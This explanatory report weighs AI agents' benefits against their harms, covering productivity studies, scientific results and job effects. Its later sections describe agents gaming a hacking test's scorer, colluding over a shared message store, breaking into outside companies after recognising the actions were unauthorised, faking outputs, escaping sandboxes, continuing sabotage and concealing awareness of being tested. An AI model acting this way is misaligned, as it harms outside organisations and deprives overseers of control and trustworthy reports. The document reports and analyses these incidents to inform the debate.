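# Would AI agents do more good than harm, and should their development be slowed?

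## What is an AI agent, and what would "net benefit" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little supervision. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, joined to software that lets it browse the web, run other programs, and read and write files. Companies sell agents for programming, research and office work. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about whether agents will do more good than harm, and about whether their makers should slow down. People on both sides often mean different things by "agent" and compare agents with different alternatives, so it helps to define the term and choose the alternative before looking at evidence.

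### The same office task, with a chatbot and with an agent

An employee at a wholesaler asks a chatbot for a polite letter reminding customers to pay their overdue invoices. The chatbot writes the letter, and the employee does everything else: finds out who owes what, fills in the amounts, decides that one longtime customer should get a phone call instead, and sends the letters. If the chatbot gets the law on late payment wrong, the mistake has no effect until a person acts on it.

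Suppose an employee gives an agent the goal of getting last quarter's overdue invoices paid. It opens the accounting software, lists the unpaid invoices, and checks the list against the bank statement to remove customers who have already paid. It plans to send an email first, a firmer one after ten days, and then a note to the manager. It writes and sends the emails, and later checks the account to see which ones led to payment. When a payment matches no invoice, it searches the correspondence for the reason. The employee may see only a summary at the end. If the agent misreads a column in the bank statement, forty customers who owe nothing get a demand for money before anyone at the firm notices.

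In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) also distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm when a user acts on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. Acting directly also increases the benefit, since the agent saves the employee a whole afternoon rather than the ten minutes of drafting that the chatbot saves.

Non-agentic AI is AI that answers, predicts or advises but does not act on the world in pursuit of a goal. Older texts call it "tool AI".

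The word "agent" has no standard definition, and companies that build agents stress different things. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that centres on the model directing its own process and use of tools. They also cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which users hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they couldn't tell how much it would do. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over long periods in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. This distinction matters little for weighing good against harm, since a team of agents pursuing a goal with little supervision is itself an agent under the definition above.

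### Agency comes in degrees

Products on sale as agents differ so much that a yes-or-no test would settle little. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to offer one. They named four characteristics instead, and argued that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how. "Write a reminder letter" leaves the wording open. "Get the invoices paid" leaves almost everything open.
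- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. The chatbot's letter passes through the employee's hands and the agent's email doesn't.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective, such as a lower total of unpaid invoices.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead. Whether the agent sends a firmer email depends on what came of the polite one.

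Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, which saves the researcher work but also takes away control. They add that the researcher would no longer need to choose which papers were relevant, and would not be able to either.

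Chan and colleagues count many factory robots as autonomous but lacking agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but do only what their designers specified, inside the factory. The researchers' model of an agent is closer to what economists call a principal-agent relationship. A principal, such as an employer, gives an agent a task without saying how to do it, and the agent's information and incentives differ from the principal's.

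Some critics object that this way of talking helps the company that built or deployed the system avoid blame, because "the agent did it" sounds like an excuse. Chan and colleagues answer that agency and responsibility are separate, since a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm without denying that the employee has agency. They chose the word to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do.

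Because agency comes in degrees, a buyer or a regulator can limit one characteristic without changing the others. For example, the wholesaler could let the agent plan the whole campaign but require a person to approve each email. Other researchers divide the range into levels of autonomy, and Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale on which the user's role runs from operator to observer. To be included in their survey, a product had to make at least three tool calls (requests to run a piece of software) on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

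Goal-directedness creates the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, an agent trained to reduce the total of unpaid invoices could bring it to zero by writing off the debts. Misuse is a different problem, in which a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm.

### What agents can do as of December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Agents running on the latest frontier models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Agents do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none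 of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

A time horizon of "a working week" describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs for the task. The usual headline figure is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time, but success rates vary between tasks of that length. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and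 had mixed results on the rest. The human experts were also new to the projects, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would probably have been quicker.

The pace has surprised people whose job is to forecast it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she guessed it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. METR has since changed its set of tasks, so later measurements are only loosely comparable with her forecast.

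The pace might rise further through recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for signs of this cycle at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling of speed also falls well short of a cycle that runs without people.

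### Compared with what, for whom, and until when

The net benefit of AI agents is the total good they do minus the total harm. It has no definite value until someone specifies what alternative the agents are compared with, whose gains and losses count, and over what period.

The agent's net benefit to the wholesaler depends on what it is compared with, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the firm has been writing off its unpaid invoices. The agent brings in $100,000 a year, and correcting its mistakes costs $20,000 in staff time, so it is worth $80,000 a year compared with no agent. But the firm could instead use a chatbot to draft the letters and pay a clerk to check and send them. If this brought in $95,000 a year, with $5,000 spent on the clerk's hours and $2,000 on the few mistakes that slip through, it would be worth $88,000. Compared with this non-agentic use of AI, the agent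 leaves the firm $8,000 a year worse off.

People often switch between these comparisons in public arguments. Someone who lists the diseases that agents may help to cure is usually comparing a world with agents to a world without them. Someone who wants AI to advise and people to act is comparing agents with non-agentic AI. Someone who calls for a slowdown is comparing agents now with the same agents later. These people can all be right about their own comparisons and still appear to contradict each other.

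The choice of whose interests count can change the answer just as much. The $80,000 figure counts only the wholesaler's gains and losses. It includes $100,000 that customers paid the wholesaler, which cancels out when both sides are counted. That leaves the $20,000 of wasted staff time, to be weighed against the value of having customers pay on time. A wider count would also include clerks whose work the agent replaces. Chan and colleagues expect the harms of agentic systems to fall often on marginalised people, or on people nobody considered, and a narrow count leaves them out. The hardest case is people who don't exist yet, and who may never exist if things go badly. Philosophers disagree about whether to count their lives, and including them can outweigh everything else.

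The period over which benefits are counted can change which choice looks better. Suppose that another year of testing before launch would halve the cost of the agent's mistakes, and that nobody will fix them once the agent is running. A firm that starts today makes $80,000 every year. A firm that waits makes nothing in the first year and $90,000 in each year after that. Over five years, the firm that starts today makes more, $400,000 compared with $360,000. Their totals are equal after nine years, and after twenty the firm that waited has made $1.71 million, compared with $1.6 million for the other. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody repairs the agent in use. If the firm could make the same repairs while the agent was running, it would gain nothing by waiting.

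### Adding up outcomes that may not happen

So far the results have been certain. For AI agents in general they aren't, and the standard way to handle this is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. With only two outcomes, a gain G and a loss L that has probability p, the sum is

EV = (1 − p) × G − p × L

A 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 200 has an expected value of 90 − 20 = 70. This is the average result per try if someone took the gamble many times. The units can be dollars, lives or years of healthy life, as long as both outcomes use the same one.

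If the loss is much less likely but much bigger, with a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000, the sum is 99 − 10,000, or −9,901. The good outcome is almost certain but barely affects the total. Doubling the gain to 200 only moves the total to −9,802, while halving the probability of the loss moves it to about −4,900. The gamble breaks even when the probability of the loss, p, equals G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. Here that is about one in 10,000. An argument over a sum like this will be mostly about p and L, and nobody has good data for either. If the gain is also 1,000,000, the total is +980,000 and the 1% chance of loss looks like a risk worth taking. Economists and philosophers have built formal models that replace these invented numbers with estimates.

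In the debate about AI, the very large loss is usually human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the risk of either is called existential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from catastrophic risk, which is harm that reaches around a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, as in the 1918 influenza pandemic. People can study what went wrong after a catastrophe and build better safeguards, but they can't do this after an existential loss, so Grey and Segerie conclude that prevention has to come first. The gamble also can't be repeated after such a loss, so nobody can count on getting its average result.

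The choice of alternative also matters here, because some of the danger may exist with or without agents. The risk that a new model adds is usually called marginal risk, which the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In the example above, building agents was worth −9,901. If the same loss of 1,000,000 has a 0.9% chance of happening without agents, then not building them is worth −9,000, and building them is worse by only 901. If that chance is 2%, perhaps because agents would have helped to stop a pandemic, then not building them is worth −20,000, and building them is better by 10,099.

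## What good do AI agents do now, and what larger benefits are claimed?

The gains in those sums were invented. To replace G with a real figure, it helps to separate the benefits of agents that researchers have measured from those that people expect later. The measured benefits come mostly from paid computer work, programming and mathematical science. The forecast benefits, which include cures for most major diseases, are much larger than anything measured so far.

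### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do whole freelance jobs. The team collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, buying samples of past work from people on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and adding some projects from elsewhere. Each project includes a written brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

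The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare their work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human's. There is no partial credit, so a nearly finished building plan counts the same as a corrupted file.

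In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The jobs it completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so they were mostly the cheaper ones. Agents often failed in basic ways, such as delivering eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, or pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next. In November 2026 the benchmark table accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. The previous version, released two months earlier, had scored 17.9% (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026).

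A rough calculation shows what 41.3% could be worth. If a client gives an agent 100 projects that would each cost $200 from a freelancer, about 41 will be good enough, which saves $8,200 before the cost of running the agent. But the client has to check the work to find out which 41. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, so checking all 100 at that speed would take 19 hours. The evaluators also had a freelancer's finished version to compare with, which a real client wouldn't have. The other 59 projects still need a freelancer and are now delayed. Freelancers also lose the $8,200 in income, so the client's saving overstates the total gain.

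The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team. A high score therefore doesn't contradict Hong's finding at Epoch AI that six models, including Fable 5.2, fell short of the standard for an employee.

### Programming

Controlled experiments on AI help for programmers began before agents were widely used, and the early results were very positive. Researchers at GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, had 95 programmers build a small web server, and those with Copilot finished about 55% faster. The 55% figure comes from a single two-hour exercise and is the most-repeated productivity number in the field, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. Cui and colleagues later ran three field experiments with 4,867 programmers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most, according to *Engineering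 Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

By contrast, METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The 16 programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also expected a speedup, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

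The 19% figure describes tools from February to June 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about agents now. The gap between the effect people perceived and the actual effect will probably stay relevant for longer, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025, and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier trial in mind.

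METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

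METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because its experiment had become less reliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done by hand. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. The refusals show that programmers like agents and expect a lot from them. They don't prove that agents help, because the programmers in early 2025 also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

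The largest measurement of agents in ordinary use comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers there from January to April 2026, after the company began offering them two coding agents. Engineers who started using one merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program, merged when the team accepts them) than they would have without it. The increase lasted all four months, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. The engineers already had older AI tools, some with an agent mode, so the 24% is a gain over those tools, and the gain over no AI could be larger.

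This study has two weaknesses that the trials don't. Engineers chose whether to use an agent, and busier ones were more likely to try one, so the 24% depends on how well a statistical model estimated what they would have done without it. The study also counts pull requests, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge don't measure value. A team can split one change into two and look twice as productive. Agents can be expensive, too. The study cites a *Fortune* report that a Meta employee used 281 billion tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge for AI) in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

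Most of these studies compare AI with no AI or with a mix of older tools. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited the code, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write the program themselves. The agent group finished faster and more accurately. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, and when everyone had to extend the program with only the chatbot to help, the agent group had little advantage left. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each student's first version, the agent group did worse at extending it. Both groups used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and results from a student exercise may not apply to professional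 work. Still, a programmer who saves time with an agent but doesn't understand the code may have trouble with it later, and a study that ends when the task is done won't detect this.

The biggest speedup on record is in AI research itself, at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimated doubling of the pace there, which falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. It also reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup clearly benefits Anthropic, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on what the resulting models do.

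### Physics and mathematics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research problems from experts in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that nobody had published. A leading specialist would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and physicists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. One problem required the agent to find a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, and solve them numerically.

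OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for an average of about $2.33 each. Without web access, it still got 46. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first because of errors in the experts' own solutions, which the experts found when they checked.

The agents did the calculations themselves, with no hints beyond the problem statement. But people had already picked the problems, made sure that each had an answer, and stated it precisely enough to check. Chandra and colleagues describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known methods extend a known result. They find current agents weak at choosing an interesting question and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that agents had made on their own. A month later, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 and its sister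 model had solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing.

Agents have gone further in mathematics, where even famous unsolved problems can be stated precisely. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a formal proof that a computer can check. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow, a smooth flow could reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and the proof establishes that it can. Chandra and colleagues count this among the important open problems that AI agents have solved, and note that in some other cases the person prompting the agent had no formal training in mathematics. Here too, people supplied the question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute had stated exactly in 2000, when it offered a million dollars for the answer.

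Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In 2026, Anthropic had about 1,000 agents spend 30 hours translating a proof of the theorem into a form that a computer can check. Such work is tedious for people and valuable to mathematicians, but it falls far short of discovering a proof.

It is hard to say how much good a theorem does. The Navier–Stokes result won't immediately improve weather forecasts. For now, its value is the knowledge itself and the evidence that agents might solve problems with more practical uses.

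### Has any of this raised output?

These studies count accepted projects, minutes, merged changes and correct answers, not a company's profits or a country's output. Gains on these measures may not lead to gains for an organisation or an economy. *Vibe Coding* cites a 2024 industry survey in which programmers widely expected personal gains from AI while their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably.

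Test scores have also risen much faster than measured gains at work. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the best field evidence on programming agents shows an increase of about a quarter in merged changes. Timing explains part of this gap, since the Microsoft data stop in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 came out in November. But the gap is also partly real, because writing code is only part of what a software company does.

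The economist Daron Acemoglu put the link between tasks and growth into a simple formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The gain in productivity for the whole economy is roughly the share of all tasks that AI takes on, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%, which gives

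0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7% in total over the decade. This is tiny next to the claims of AI companies. He drew his inputs from studies of early chatbots and coding assistants, though, and agents may have changed both of them. If AI took on 30% of tasks at half the cost, the same formula would give 15%. The formula also leaves out entirely new products and discoveries, and the largest claims depend on those.

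### The claim that AI could cure most diseases

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for very large benefits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from an AI that doesn't yet exist, one that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. He assumes a company could run millions of copies, each working faster than a human, and calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

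Amodei imagines these copies doing much more than analysing data. They would work as biologists who choose the questions, design the experiments, tell laboratory staff or robots what to do, and decide what to try next. The argument depends on their being agents in this full sense.

Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries that make the rest possible, such as cheap genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. A few talented people make a large share of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. If talent limits the rate of discovery, a vast supply of it should raise that rate, and he guesses the increase would be tenfold or more. Biology and medicine would then make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. By then, he expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases,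 the elimination of most cancer, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

In 2024 Amodei dated his forecast from the arrival of such a system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", or between 2031 and 2036, and he expects it to speed up economic growth greatly. The measured evidence supports parts of this argument, since agents can now carry out expert calculations and prove important theorems. The evidence is weakest for their ability to choose research questions, which matters most if a few well-chosen discoveries drive progress.

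### What could hold the benefits back

New medical treatments have to be tested on people, which takes time however clever the researchers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight more to get through clinical trials and approval. If AI agents made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4. Even if they made discovery instant, trials and approval would still take eight years.

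Amodei anticipated this objection. In the 2024 essay he lists slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the things that limit what intelligence can do, which is why he predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. Statistical theory supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Covid-19 vaccines went from design to approval in under a year. Better drugs would also fail less often, and if twice as many passed their trials there would be twice as many cures, even if each took as long as before. But a larger effect doesn't help much when the disease develops slowly. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia have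 to wait for some of the untreated patients to develop it, and some side effects take years to appear.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity, and to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from building useful products on it, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came a generation or more later, when owners redesigned the whole factory around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and professionals there have good reason to insist on evidence first. They also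 warn against reading too much into tests, since passing a bar exam is weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job.

One reply is that people have taken up AI unusually quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that it has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026, although use probably remained below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly answered this by arguing that the number of users matters less than how much of people's work depends on the technology, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user.

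Agents give more reason than chatbots do to doubt the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to suit electric motors, but an agent can work from the same brief and files that a freelancer would get. The rise to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that for some work the client may have to reorganise very little. The result is weaker evidence about hospitals, and the index deliberately excludes projects where the worker has to deal with clients or colleagues.

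AI research has fewer of these bottlenecks than almost any other field. Its experiments run on computers, no regulator has to approve each one, and the company that builds the agents is the first to use them. If the sceptics are right about medicine and METR is right about Anthropic, agents will become far more capable well before most of the promised cures reach patients.

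## What harm have agents done, and how likely is far greater harm?

More capable agents can also do more damage. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers while being tested on their hacking ability. These break-ins are the best-documented harms that agents have done without anyone directing them to, and much of the debate about catastrophe now starts from them.

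### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store they all used. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

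The agents were trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from the safety group Redwood Research, notes in a summary of the same title that within four hours they had a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check their records and disqualify a flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to make the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag.

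One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to collect information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised an attack was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. More than 7% of the records METR examined contained output the agents had faked, though these were small, obvious trials, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

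The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. OpenAI noticed on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. One of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about it.

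OpenAI blames its training, the test and its own precautions. Cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and the training had rewarded it. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI hadn't switched on its usual monitoring for these tests, and it says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the comparison favors the current monitor.

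METR's investigation had limits too. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which METR says are often unreliable. The investigation's scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The other companies' incidents began with a human error at Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems' hacking skills, whose test environments left agents connected to the real internet. At OpenAI, an agent got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, a difference Reuters stresses in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

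Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
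- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

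Anthropic first described the earliest three cases it found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was simulated. It later changed its mind. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it kept going in most reruns.

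The break-ins were rare. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents it found there involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But when its researchers recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The break-ins were therefore probably rare in the original runs more because the situation seldom arose than because the model held back. In the recreated situation, two newer models did something severely harmful about 30% of the time.

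Meta and Google have disclosed less. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems, according to people cited in Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta said the model hadn't escaped from a secure environment or carried out a sophisticated attack. Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies in May after misidentifying them as part of its test. Google said the model stopped each time it identified a company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

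The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access, but its *Incident Report* describes sustained action by agents against real people and organisations. AISI ran 122 tests with seven models in late July, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

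### Did the agents "go rogue"?

News coverage often described the agents as having gone rogue, including the headline of Osmonbekov (2026), which reported that Meta was the third major AI lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit this. There is a good case against the word "rogue", because it suggests a machine that has turned against its makers, whereas these agents were told to hack something and hacked more than they should have. Their developers had removed the usual safeguards, and at three of the four companies someone had left the test environment unsealed. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or hid what they did. On this view, the remedy is ordinary engineering: seal the test environment, state which targets are allowed, and watch the agents while they work. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Osmonbekov interviewed,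 was surprised that the companies hadn't been monitoring the agents in real time.

This description fits Google's case well but OpenAI's poorly. OpenAI's agents had no instruction to work together or to attack an outside company, and nobody had accidentally connected them to the internet. Some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. Others stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. This behaviour was misaligned, even though it grew out of an assigned task and involved no rebellion. The motive also matters less than the word "rogue" implies, since deleting a company's records does the same damage even if the agent was trying to pass a test.

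### Better behaviour in tests

Newer models do better on some of these measures. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent, and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

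AISI also looked for models that would sabotage AI research without being asked, and found none. It then tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

These results are hard to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a test in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

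Tests could also overstate how often models do harm. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things in a test that it would avoid in real use. So the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that training can change how a model behaves in a sandbox, but weaker evidence about how often it will misbehave outside one.

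### Jobs for young workers

Agents can also do harm when they work as intended, most obviously to people whose work they replace. Beginners may be especially exposed, because employers often give them the well-defined tasks that AI does best.

In a 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, not the share of young people AI has put out of work. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount hasn't discernibly fallen.

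Canadian data give less reason to blame AI for the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy may explain much of the decline.

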